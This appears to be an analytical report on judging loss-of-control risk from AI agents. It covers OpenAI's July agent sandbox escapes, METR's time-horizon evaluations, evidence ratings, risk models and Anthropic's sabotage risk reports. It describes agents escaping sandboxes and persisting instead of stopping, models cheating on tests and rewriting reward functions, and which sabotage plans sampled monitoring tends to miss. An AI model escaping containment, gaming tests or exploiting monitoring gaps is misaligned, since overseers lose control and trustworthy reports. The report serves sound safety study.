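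A related dispute concerns the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at High. In February, critics accused the company of omitting safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that these were required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. The July agents operated for days, so Johnson asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI had been monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in this incident. The danger arose before any decision about wider use, during tests meant to establish how dangerous the models were.

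### When an agent completes, stops or escapes

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) separates the agent's contribution to loss-of-control incidents from the environment's. It describes an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task. Each attempt can end the task in one of three ways: the agent completes it within its limits, stops safely by reporting a problem or asking for help, or escapes its scope by causing an effect outside those limits. If none of these happens, the agent keeps trying until its budget of attempts runs out.

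Let *a* be the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits on a given attempt, and *b* the chance that the environment lets it succeed. The chance of an escape on that attempt is *a* × *b*. Let *g* be the chance that the agent stops safely. If the task is impossible, nobody intervenes and these chances stay constant, the chance that an agent with unlimited attempts eventually escapes is

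*ab* / (*ab* + *g*)

Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 10% chance of trying something forbidden, the sandbox fails to block 20% of forbidden actions, and the agent has a 2% chance of stopping safely. The chance of escape on each attempt is then 2%, the same as the chance of stopping, so the agent has a 50% chance of eventually escaping. If it never stops, that chance is 100%. If its chance of stopping on each attempt is 18%, the chance of eventual escape falls to 10%, although the agent is no less capable and the sandbox is no stronger. Limiting the agent with the 2% chance of stopping to ten attempts would reduce its chance of escape from 50% to about 17%.

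Some experiments support this emphasis on stopping. In one that Bouke discusses, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of impossible coding tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for human review. This option may have made the model more likely to stop, less likely to try cheating, or both. The July incident also fits the idea that impossible tasks are risky. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

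Another experiment varied both the agents' constraints and their opportunities to cause a forbidden effect. When they had no opportunity, the agents never caused one. When they had an opportunity, they did so about 9% of the time with intact constraints and 55% of the time with weakened constraints. This is fairly direct evidence that access and disposition multiply each other's effects, much as the fault tree's AND conditions suggest.

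Bouke also examined 22 incidents reported between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's authorised scope. The other two were deliberate experiments whose effects stayed inside the sandbox. Nineteen cases involved an open internet connection from an environment meant to be isolated. In 13 cases, the agent reportedly continued instead of stopping, and five reports have no information on whether it stopped. Bouke infers that loss of control often results from the combination of persistent agents and permissive boundaries.

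In other reported cases, the agent behaved better than the systems around it. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration mistake made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Judged only by the outcome, this model would look as persistent as one that never tried to stop.

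Organisations mostly write incident reports after an agent has succeeded, and an attempt that a sandbox blocks may never become an incident, so the figure of 20 out of 22 does not mean that environments usually fail. Bouke acknowledges that the reports do not show how many attempts the environment blocked. Existing tests cannot fill the gap either. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations in the study even partially distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and none published everything needed to estimate all the probabilities in the model.

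The figure also does not show that access matters more than ability. As Bouke notes, the chance that an environment allows an action to succeed depends partly on which action the agent chooses. An ordinary model might fail to escape a sandbox that an expert hacker can escape. Ability therefore affects *b*, even though *b* describes what the environment allows.

### The systems-safety critique

Systems-safety engineers argue that an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. In their STAMP method, people and software act as controllers that keep a process within safe limits, using commands to influence it and feedback to monitor it. An accident happens when this control structure fails to enforce the limits. Engineers use a related technique, STPA, to look for ways this could happen, such as a command that comes too late or feedback that never arrives.

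*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this approach to AI systems. It argues that each system might operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a dangerous state. On this view, a capability threshold measures the wrong thing, because it assesses a component when safety depends on the structure around it. Classifying a model as safe or dangerous under this method would require knowing who could stop it and how quickly.

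*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. It does not use fault trees, because these trace accidents to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may involve neither a failed part nor a clear trigger.

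Their analysis identifies hazards that a test of the model would miss. A command to stop an agent may arrive after the agent has done the damage. Published safety frameworks name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Exceptions to permissions may accumulate, the company may remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and agents may produce more code than reviewers can check. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

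The July incident fits this account well. OpenAI had people who noticed the agents' behaviour and people with the authority to stop the tests, but the information did not lead to a decision in time. The company has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the attack took days, but Carlucci and colleagues question whether such delays are short enough given how fast agents can act.

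Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could identify possible hazards but not confirm that any company has them. One of their methods assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, which makes it less suited to a misaligned model. The STAMP study does not address alignment and leaves open whether its approach would work for systems at or above human level.

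The studies also give a reason to keep measuring capabilities. Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard that safeguards may not match the capabilities of the model in use, and a company cannot check for this mismatch without knowing how capable the model is. They present their methods as a complement to tests of models. The systems-safety critique is most convincing in that form, as an argument against relying on capability thresholds alone.

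### Access or ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument for focusing on access in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. A very capable system need not be powerful, because people and institutions decide what it can control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to focus more on preventing AI systems from gaining power than on capability itself. The tools they propose are familiar ones, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs).

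The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute support this view. A small model with an internet connection sent a false tip to the police, which a much stronger model could not have done without a connection. Access is also easier to inspect than ability in some ways. A company can list the accounts it has given an agent, but it may never be sure that a test has revealed everything the agent can do.

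People who put more weight on ability reply that a capable enough model can defeat any fixed restriction. In July, OpenAI's agents gained internet access without authorisation. The company rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back online the next day. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded, after trials with GPT 5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent that is good at hacking. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

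This reply is stronger when there are many agents. Suppose a sandbox lets through one escape attempt in 10,000. An agent that makes ten independent attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting out. If 1,200 agents each make ten such attempts, the chance that at least one gets out is about 70%. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, the sandbox may soon stop working for all of them. More capable models would also find weaknesses more often than once in 10,000 attempts.

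Those who emphasise access can respond that restrictions can be strengthened. After the incident, OpenAI designed its controls so that one compromised task would not by itself give agents access to the internet. It could also test some models on machines with no network connection, where skill at attacking networks would be much less useful. Even a restriction that eventually fails can still be enough if somebody notices the breach and stops the agent. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after catching an agent in another excursion. Agents were therefore still getting past restrictions, but OpenAI was able to detect at least one of them.

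Detection is a weak basis for control if it improves more slowly than the models do. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that this is already happening, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a company under competitive pressure would have a reason to cut it back.

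Ability also affects access because people choose to give more capable models more of it. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Anthropic thinks better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could cause keeps growing. As models become more useful, people give up more by refusing them access. A model can therefore gain power by doing good work, without hacking anything or persuading anyone.

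Access can make a weak model dangerous, but restrictions that contain one model may not contain a more capable one. A company that relies on restricted access therefore has to know how capable a model its restrictions can contain, and retest them for each stronger model. OpenAI plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments where its models operate. That could make it more like Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which already takes access into account.

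## From test scores to an estimate of risk

A company that limits what its model can access still has to judge how likely the remaining access is to lead to harm, and no test measures that directly. To estimate that probability from a test score, the company has to infer what the model can actually do, whether it could do the same outside the test, how close that ability would bring it to causing a particular harm, and how likely the harm is once other factors are included. Each inference can be wrong, and some errors overstate the risk while others understate it.

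METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is a useful example because METR went most of the way from a score to a statement about risk and published its reasoning. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long.

### Following one score

To get this figure, METR had the model attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of these tasks, METR had also timed skilled people it paid to do the same work. It then used the model's results to fit an S-shaped curve showing the chance of success at each task length, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The figure therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended.

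The score may misstate the model's ability. Weak elicitation makes it too low. In a rough comparison on a somewhat different set of tasks, the same model had a time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's own Codex software, so a tester who used only that software would have reported less than half of METR's figure. Faulty tasks also lower the score, and the estimate rose to about 3 hours 30 minutes without seven that METR identified. Deliberate underperformance would lower it too. Cheating can raise the score. METR counted attempts that exploited a flaw in the task as failures, and counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. The statistical uncertainty ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours, which includes both higher estimates but not the Codex result.

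METR could not check everything itself, so it relied on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. If either assurance was false, the score was too low.

A model may also do better or worse outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can usually mark the answers. Most real work is messier, and METR had found that agents do worse on messy tasks. A model trying to survive on the internet would also face opponents, such as fraud investigators, who are missing from the tasks. Both differences make the score overstate real-world ability. But a test can also leave out things that would help. METR tested agents working alone, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shared discoveries and probably got further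 that way than one of them could have alone. In 2025 METR treated its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real ability. That fitted its experience of agents until then, but the July attack makes it harder to defend.

To connect ability to a threat, METR asked what two dangerous developments would require: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication. If researchers still have to spend a tenth of the original time checking the work, they can't become more than ten times as fast, even if the model does the rest instantly. A larger speed-up therefore requires nearly full automation, which seemed out of reach for agents that would fail at least half of the tasks that take an expert 20 hours. METR had no similar calculation for rogue replication. It judged that replication would require more than a 20-hour time horizon because the work would be complicated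 and adversarial. An analysis that overlooks an easier route to harm at this stage will underestimate the risk.

METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from such agents over the next six months was "very low", provided that progress stayed on trend. It did not quantify the risk, which would have required estimating whether a model would attempt a takeover, what it could access and who would notice. METR could leave these estimates out because it was making an inability argument. But people can easily disagree about what evidence is enough to call a risk "very low". For example, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about automated research in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support it.

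### Whether the time-horizon argument still holds

METR's safety argument depended on a high-end forecast staying below 20 hours. To make the forecast, METR estimated many plausible growth rates from past models, allowed for the chance that OpenAI was already using similarly capable models internally, and took a figure near the top of the resulting range. The result was about 13 and a half hours by April 2026.

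The tests could not measure time horizons as long as 20 hours. To estimate the longest they could measure, METR combined the best result that any agent had achieved on each task, as though a single agent had achieved them all. This imaginary agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. The tests could therefore show that a model was far below 20 hours, but they gave little information about a model that was close.

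Models reached that region within months. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes came entirely from the tasks and the software that ran them, because the models were the same. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Understanding AI notes that the margin of error was 5 to 66 hours. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, adds that the tests included only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

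In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes | About 11 hours |
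| Left out | No estimate given | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |

Whether cheating counted as failure or success changed the estimate by about 40% for the earlier model and by a factor of more than 20 for Sol. With cheating left out, the margin of error ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

It isn't obvious which treatment suits loss of control. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring software engineering, since a model that extracts the expected answer from hidden code has not done the engineering, and 270 hours would be an absurd estimate of how well Sol writes software. But a model trying to escape its surroundings would have to do roughly the same thing, finding and exploiting flaws in them. Counting every such attempt as a failure therefore leaves out an ability that matters for this threat.

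METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. This is a weaker kind of argument than the one METR made in 2025, when it measured how far a model was from a dangerous level. In 2026 it argued that the new model resembled others that had not yet caused a catastrophe. An evaluator could make that argument at every release, even as the models as a group moved closer to the dangerous level.

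AI models have probably passed the 20-hour threshold for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its simulated network The Last Ones, and by December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into its much harder successor in every run that finished. Nobody was defending that network, so the result does not show that a copy of either model could survive while people hunted for it. But a developer can no longer rule out rogue replication just by saying that models fail at tasks that take an expert 20 hours.

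The idea behind the measure has held up better than the measurements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and finds that the time a person needs for a task is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. METR lacks enough long tasks, which are expensive to build and time. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes to focus instead on incidents inside AI companies, whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

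### Rating the evidence instead of the risk

In their October 2026 assessment, Uuk and colleagues deal with the same uncertainty by assessing the evidence instead of estimating a probability. They ask how good the evidence is that models have each of eight properties that threat models link to loss of control. They chose 19 studies and, because some bear on more than one property, assessed 25 study-property pairs.

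For each pair, three of them separately judged three kinds of validity, which correspond to the early links between a score and a risk. Construct validity is whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure. Content validity is whether it covers all the important parts of that property. External validity is whether the result would carry over to realistic conditions. They marked each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

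Uuk and colleagues used a fixed rule to turn each study's marks into a verdict. If any mark was "insufficient", they rated the evidence speculative. Otherwise, they rated the property highly plausible if at least two marks were "reasonable", and weakly plausible if most were "caution". If the study had found that models lacked the property, they rated it highly or weakly implausible instead. They then combined the verdicts for each property and checked how the results would change with stricter or more lenient raters.

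| Property | Assessments for and against | Rating | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
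| Reward hacking | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Overall, they rate loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the evidence and is not a probability. Even a very likely danger could get this rating if all the experiments on it were artificial, as several of these were. In one of the two studies of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in staged crises where a model could keep its goal only by doing something harmful. In most of the deception studies, the researchers prompted or strongly guided the model. In one study of reward hacking,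 models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function less than 1% of the time, though nobody had trained them to do this. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

The 19 studies include METR's original paper on time horizons as evidence of agency. It received "caution" ratings on all three kinds of validity. Nobody has yet shown that skill at software tasks carries over to dangerous work, and METR also had to rely on judgement for that step.

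No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suggest this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape would risk letting it escape. They therefore warn regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for loss of control as for dangers with simpler causes. This is a fair point, although under their own rule a study can still reach the top rating with "reasonable" ratings for the other two kinds of validity. Only one study reached the top rating, and it provided evidence against a property.

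That study was Google DeepMind's work on situational awareness in the models of early 2025. Such ratings can go out of date quickly. The assessment covers models only up to mid-2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made gains on some of Google DeepMind's awareness tests in early 2026, so "weakly implausible" is no longer a safe description of the newest models.

The "speculative" rating for replication has a different problem. Under the rule, one study for and one against cancel out. But the two studies here, the Fudan group's experiments and the UK institute's RepliBench, simplified different parts of the task. Together they are more informative than a rating that treats them as contradictory.

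The raters agreed reasonably well. All three gave the same mark in 60% of the 75 cases, and at least two did in all but one. This is less impressive given that almost four-fifths of the individual marks were "caution". The choice of studies could also have biased the results, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential papers, and striking positive findings get more attention than null results. As they point out, this makes it more notable that the evidence reached only "weakly plausible".

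They decline to combine the eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control. In the threat models, the properties are necessary contributors, but nobody knows whether all of them together would be sufficient, and there is no validated model of how they combine. The properties may also depend on one another. For example, a model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it. Adding up the ratings would hide these problems, so declining is sensible. But a company deciding whether to release a model still has to weigh the properties together, and will do it by intuition if it has no method.

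### Modelling risk in numbers

SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, wants to replace that intuition with explicit numbers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied methods like those used in the nuclear industry to AI-assisted hacking by criminals and governments. They object that a capability threshold does not measure risk, so a company that adds safeguards when a model crosses one cannot tell how much the safeguards help or whether they are enough. Thresholds also treat each capability in isolation.

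They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one, the expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as getting initial access or moving from one machine to another. They assumed the attack fails if any step fails. They then used data on past attacks to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and had an expert review the result.

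The next task was to connect these factors to benchmark scores. They used Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. For a series of increasingly hard tasks, they asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI able to solve that task, and to estimate each factor in the attack. For each step, the experts gave its chance of success on the assumption that the previous step had worked. If *B* is the benchmark result, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

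*P*(step 1 | *B*) × *P*(step 2 | step 1, *B*) × … × *P*(last step | step before it, *B*)

This doesn't require the steps to be independent, since each estimate already takes the previous step and the model's general level into account.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their differences and estimated again. The work takes weeks or months, because one scenario requires about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to play five different experts.

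They put the results into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each factor to those that affect it and gives each a range of likely values. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible damage that reflects the experts' uncertainty about each factor.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. An AI able to solve every task in the benchmarks increased it much further. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and their own comparisons support this advice. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities,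 such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI.

The method can also produce results that reflect how the estimates were made rather than the actual risk. In two scenarios, current AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts had argued that unreliable tools would hinder attackers, but they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original data, which lowers the average even if attackers do no worse.

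Murray and colleagues began with hacking because AI was already giving attackers meaningful help with crimes that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so hacking might give early warning of other dangers. It is also a comparatively easy place to start because there is data on past attacks, an agreed catalogue of the steps in an attack, and benchmarks that resemble some of those steps. The data is incomplete, though, because victims often keep quiet and failed attempts rarely become public.

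### What is missing for loss of control

There is no equivalent data for loss of control because no severe case has occurred. This means nobody can start with how often one happens without a given ability and then adjust that figure. The incidents of 2026 help estimate how likely some of the steps are, such as an agent getting past a sandbox, but organisations rarely publish how many attempts their defences blocked.

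Researchers also have no agreed list of the steps that lead to loss of control. They still disagree about whether self-replication belongs on it, and a model that sabotages its successor from inside the company would take almost entirely different steps from one that escapes. A calculation for one path covers only the risk from that path, and the total risk is higher by an unknown amount if other paths exist.

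The number of attempts may be the hardest factor to estimate. In the models of hacking, it depends on people, and criminals have shown for decades that they will try. In active loss of control, it depends on the AI's propensity to try, which capability benchmarks don't measure. Propensity also varies with the software and instructions around the AI, as OpenAI found after the July incident, so experts would have to estimate the number of attempts separately for each setting.

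Finally, the steps may share a hidden cause. A misaligned model that recognises tests might be more likely to try to escape and to hide its attempts, and it might also have held back on the tests that supplied the estimates. The formula above could account for the first two effects if the experts knew about them. It could not correct for the model holding back, because *B* itself would then be wrong.

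To see how these conditions affect an estimate, suppose that an escape has four steps and the experts agree on a range for the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Lowest plausible chance | Highest plausible chance |
|---|---|---|
| A model tries to escape during a given year | 1% | 50% |
| It gets past the company's restrictions | 5% | 50% |
| It stays hidden long enough to establish itself | 2% | 40% |
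| It does severe harm before people regain control | 1% | 20% |
| **All four** | **1 in 10 million** | **1 in 50** |

The width of each range is reasonable for something that has never happened, but the highest total is 200,000 times the lowest. That gap overstates the uncertainty if the experts' errors are independent, because the experts are unlikely to be too low, or too high, on all four steps at once. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total is about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is still a factor of 500. If the errors tend to go together, because someone who is too relaxed about one step is too relaxed about all of them, the range widens towards the figures in the table.

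The example also shows that a better capability test might help only a little. A hacking test would be most informative about the step of getting past the restrictions. If testers could establish the chance of that step exactly, the uncertainty in the total would fall only from a factor of 500 to about 320. Establishing the chance that the model tries would reduce it to about 120. These figures depend on the invented ranges, but in general the total is about as uncertain as its least certain parts, and for loss of control those are mostly not abilities.

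### The case for risk thresholds

Other industries set limits on risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The total in the invented example could be above or below either nuclear limit.

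Koessler and colleagues at GovAI argue that AI companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, so they might as well say how much. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable because it wants to go ahead. The limit can also bring the company's conduct closer to what society would tolerate and help the company spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. The company remains free to change its safeguards as better ones appear, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

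They see two ways to use such a limit. A company can estimate the risk of a release and compare it directly with the limit, as is usual in other industries. Or it can work backwards from the limit to the level of capability at which the risk would become too high, and use that as its capability threshold. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them. This would fill a gap, since Stix and colleagues found in 2025 that neither Anthropic nor Google had derived its threshold for AI research from an estimate of loss-of-control risk.

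The main objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to hold anyone to. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and add that a limit would give companies an incentive to produce low ones. In the invented example, a company that wanted to release its model could argue that the chance of the model trying to escape was 1% rather than 10%. That would cut the estimated risk tenfold, and no outsider could prove the company wrong.

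Working backwards from a risk threshold does not remove the uncertainty, because the same risk threshold could justify an extremely strict capability threshold or none at all. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the company wants to know how good its model may be at getting past restrictions. If the probabilities of the other three steps are at the top of their ranges, the model's chance of getting past the restrictions must stay below 0.025%. If they are at the bottom, the risk is within the limit even for a model that always gets past the restrictions.

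A regulator could require the top of the estimated range to stay below the limit. Companies would then have a reason to reduce the uncertainty, because it would make the limit harder to meet. But loss of control is so poorly understood that this rule might in effect ban every capable model, including many that are safe. Some people would welcome that, but the ban would reflect a decision about how to act under uncertainty more than a measurement of risk. Koessler and colleagues list that decision as one of three value judgements behind any risk threshold, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should matter. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make these choices.

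Risk models are more reliable for comparing options than for estimating total risk. If better monitoring halves the chance that an AI model stays hidden and changes nothing else, it halves the risk from that path, whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500,000. A company could therefore choose between safeguards without knowing the total risk. It could also find out which disagreements matter, because two experts who have written down a figure for every step can see exactly where they differ. But the company still wouldn't know whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the AI model.

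## Arguing about the whole model instead of one threshold

A company that cannot calculate a model's risk can still write a safety case explaining why it thinks the risk is acceptable, in enough detail for other people to challenge it. Once the company can no longer rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold, arguing that the model is incapable of causing the harm (an inability argument) is not enough, and the company needs other reasons.

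### Unable, contained or unwilling

Besides arguing that a model is unable to cause a harm, a developer can argue that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model is not disposed to try. In the simplest version, the chance of the harm is

chance that the model tries × chance that it is able × chance that the safeguards fail

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to sabotage its developer's research, a 1% chance of being able to, and safeguards that would miss half of such attempts. The chance of sabotage getting past the safeguards is then 1 in 2,000, mainly because the model is so unlikely to be capable of it. If its successor has a 50% chance of being able to, the risk rises to 1 in 40. To get back to 1 in 2,000, the developer has to reduce the other two factors by a combined factor of 50, for example by cutting the chance of trying to 1% and the share of missed attempts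 to 10%.

Those reductions are hard to demonstrate. If a model keeps failing at a task despite good elicitation, that is fairly direct evidence that it cannot do the task. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a good disposition, because a model hiding a bad disposition would behave well too. Safeguards that worked on one model may fail on a more capable one. As models become more capable, developers therefore have to rely more on safeguards and disposition, while the evidence for both gets weaker.

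### How Anthropic came to write risk reports

Anthropic's older policy required an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The company would have to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for making such a case, using models that had not reached the threshold.

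On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it either, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model, published the same day, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule out the threshold. On one task, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

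The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with about one in six employees thinking otherwise.

Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty when it launched Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model reached the threshold. It could then argue about a model's risk without first settling that question.

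Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy along these lines. Anthropic (2026) now promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report is to explain how its models' capabilities, the threat models and the company's safeguards fit together, and how high the overall risk is. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that could add significant risk.

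The rewrite also removed the threshold that Opus 4.6 had nearly reached. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in their GovAI analysis that the remaining threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, was Anthropic's previous definition of the next level up. The affirmative case, previously an obligation, became a recommendation to the industry. The timing is awkward, since Anthropic thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross the old threshold. But it had just published something close to an affirmative case for Opus 4.6, so the rewrite changed what Anthropic was obliged to do more than what it did in practice.

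### Inside the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The report does not cover people deliberately using the model to cause harm.

Two of Anthropic's four main claims are about the model's disposition. Anthropic argues that its training is relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, and that its alignment assessment found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. For this assessment, staff tested the model in simulated scenarios, examined its internal states and monitored its early use.

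The other two claims are about what Opus 4.6 is able to do. One is that it is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment. The other is that it cannot carry out long enough plans, or reason well enough without its reasoning being visible, to do ambitious harm under the company's safeguards.

Some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not keep a secret is that it sometimes made simple mistakes, such as getting dates wrong or deleting files by accident. Anthropic doubts that such a model could keep one across many tests. When a monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed a suspicious side task unnoticed only 18% of the time. The argument from simple mistakes will not last, because Anthropic's customers want models that make fewer of them.

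The safeguards include human review of code before it enters shared codebases, and an AI supervisor that checks at least a tenth of the coding agent's edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. If the supervisor picked a tenth of actions at random, it would have an 88% chance of checking at least one step in a plan with 20 incriminating steps, and a 10% chance of catching the step in a plan with only one. Monitoring therefore works best against plans that need many suspicious actions, and works badly against many small failures that each look like an honest mistake.

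For this reason, Anthropic assesses sabotage as eight pathways rather than as a single ability. For each pathway, it asks how many misaligned actions would be needed and how complex they would be, and rates the factors that make the pathway unlikely.

| Pathway | Actions required | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other main factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor safety research on purpose, across the board | Many, simple | Strong | Weak | |
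| Sabotaging selected safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Planting security flaws for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary computer security |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate | |
| Copying itself out and operating alone | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Likely detection, limited stakes |
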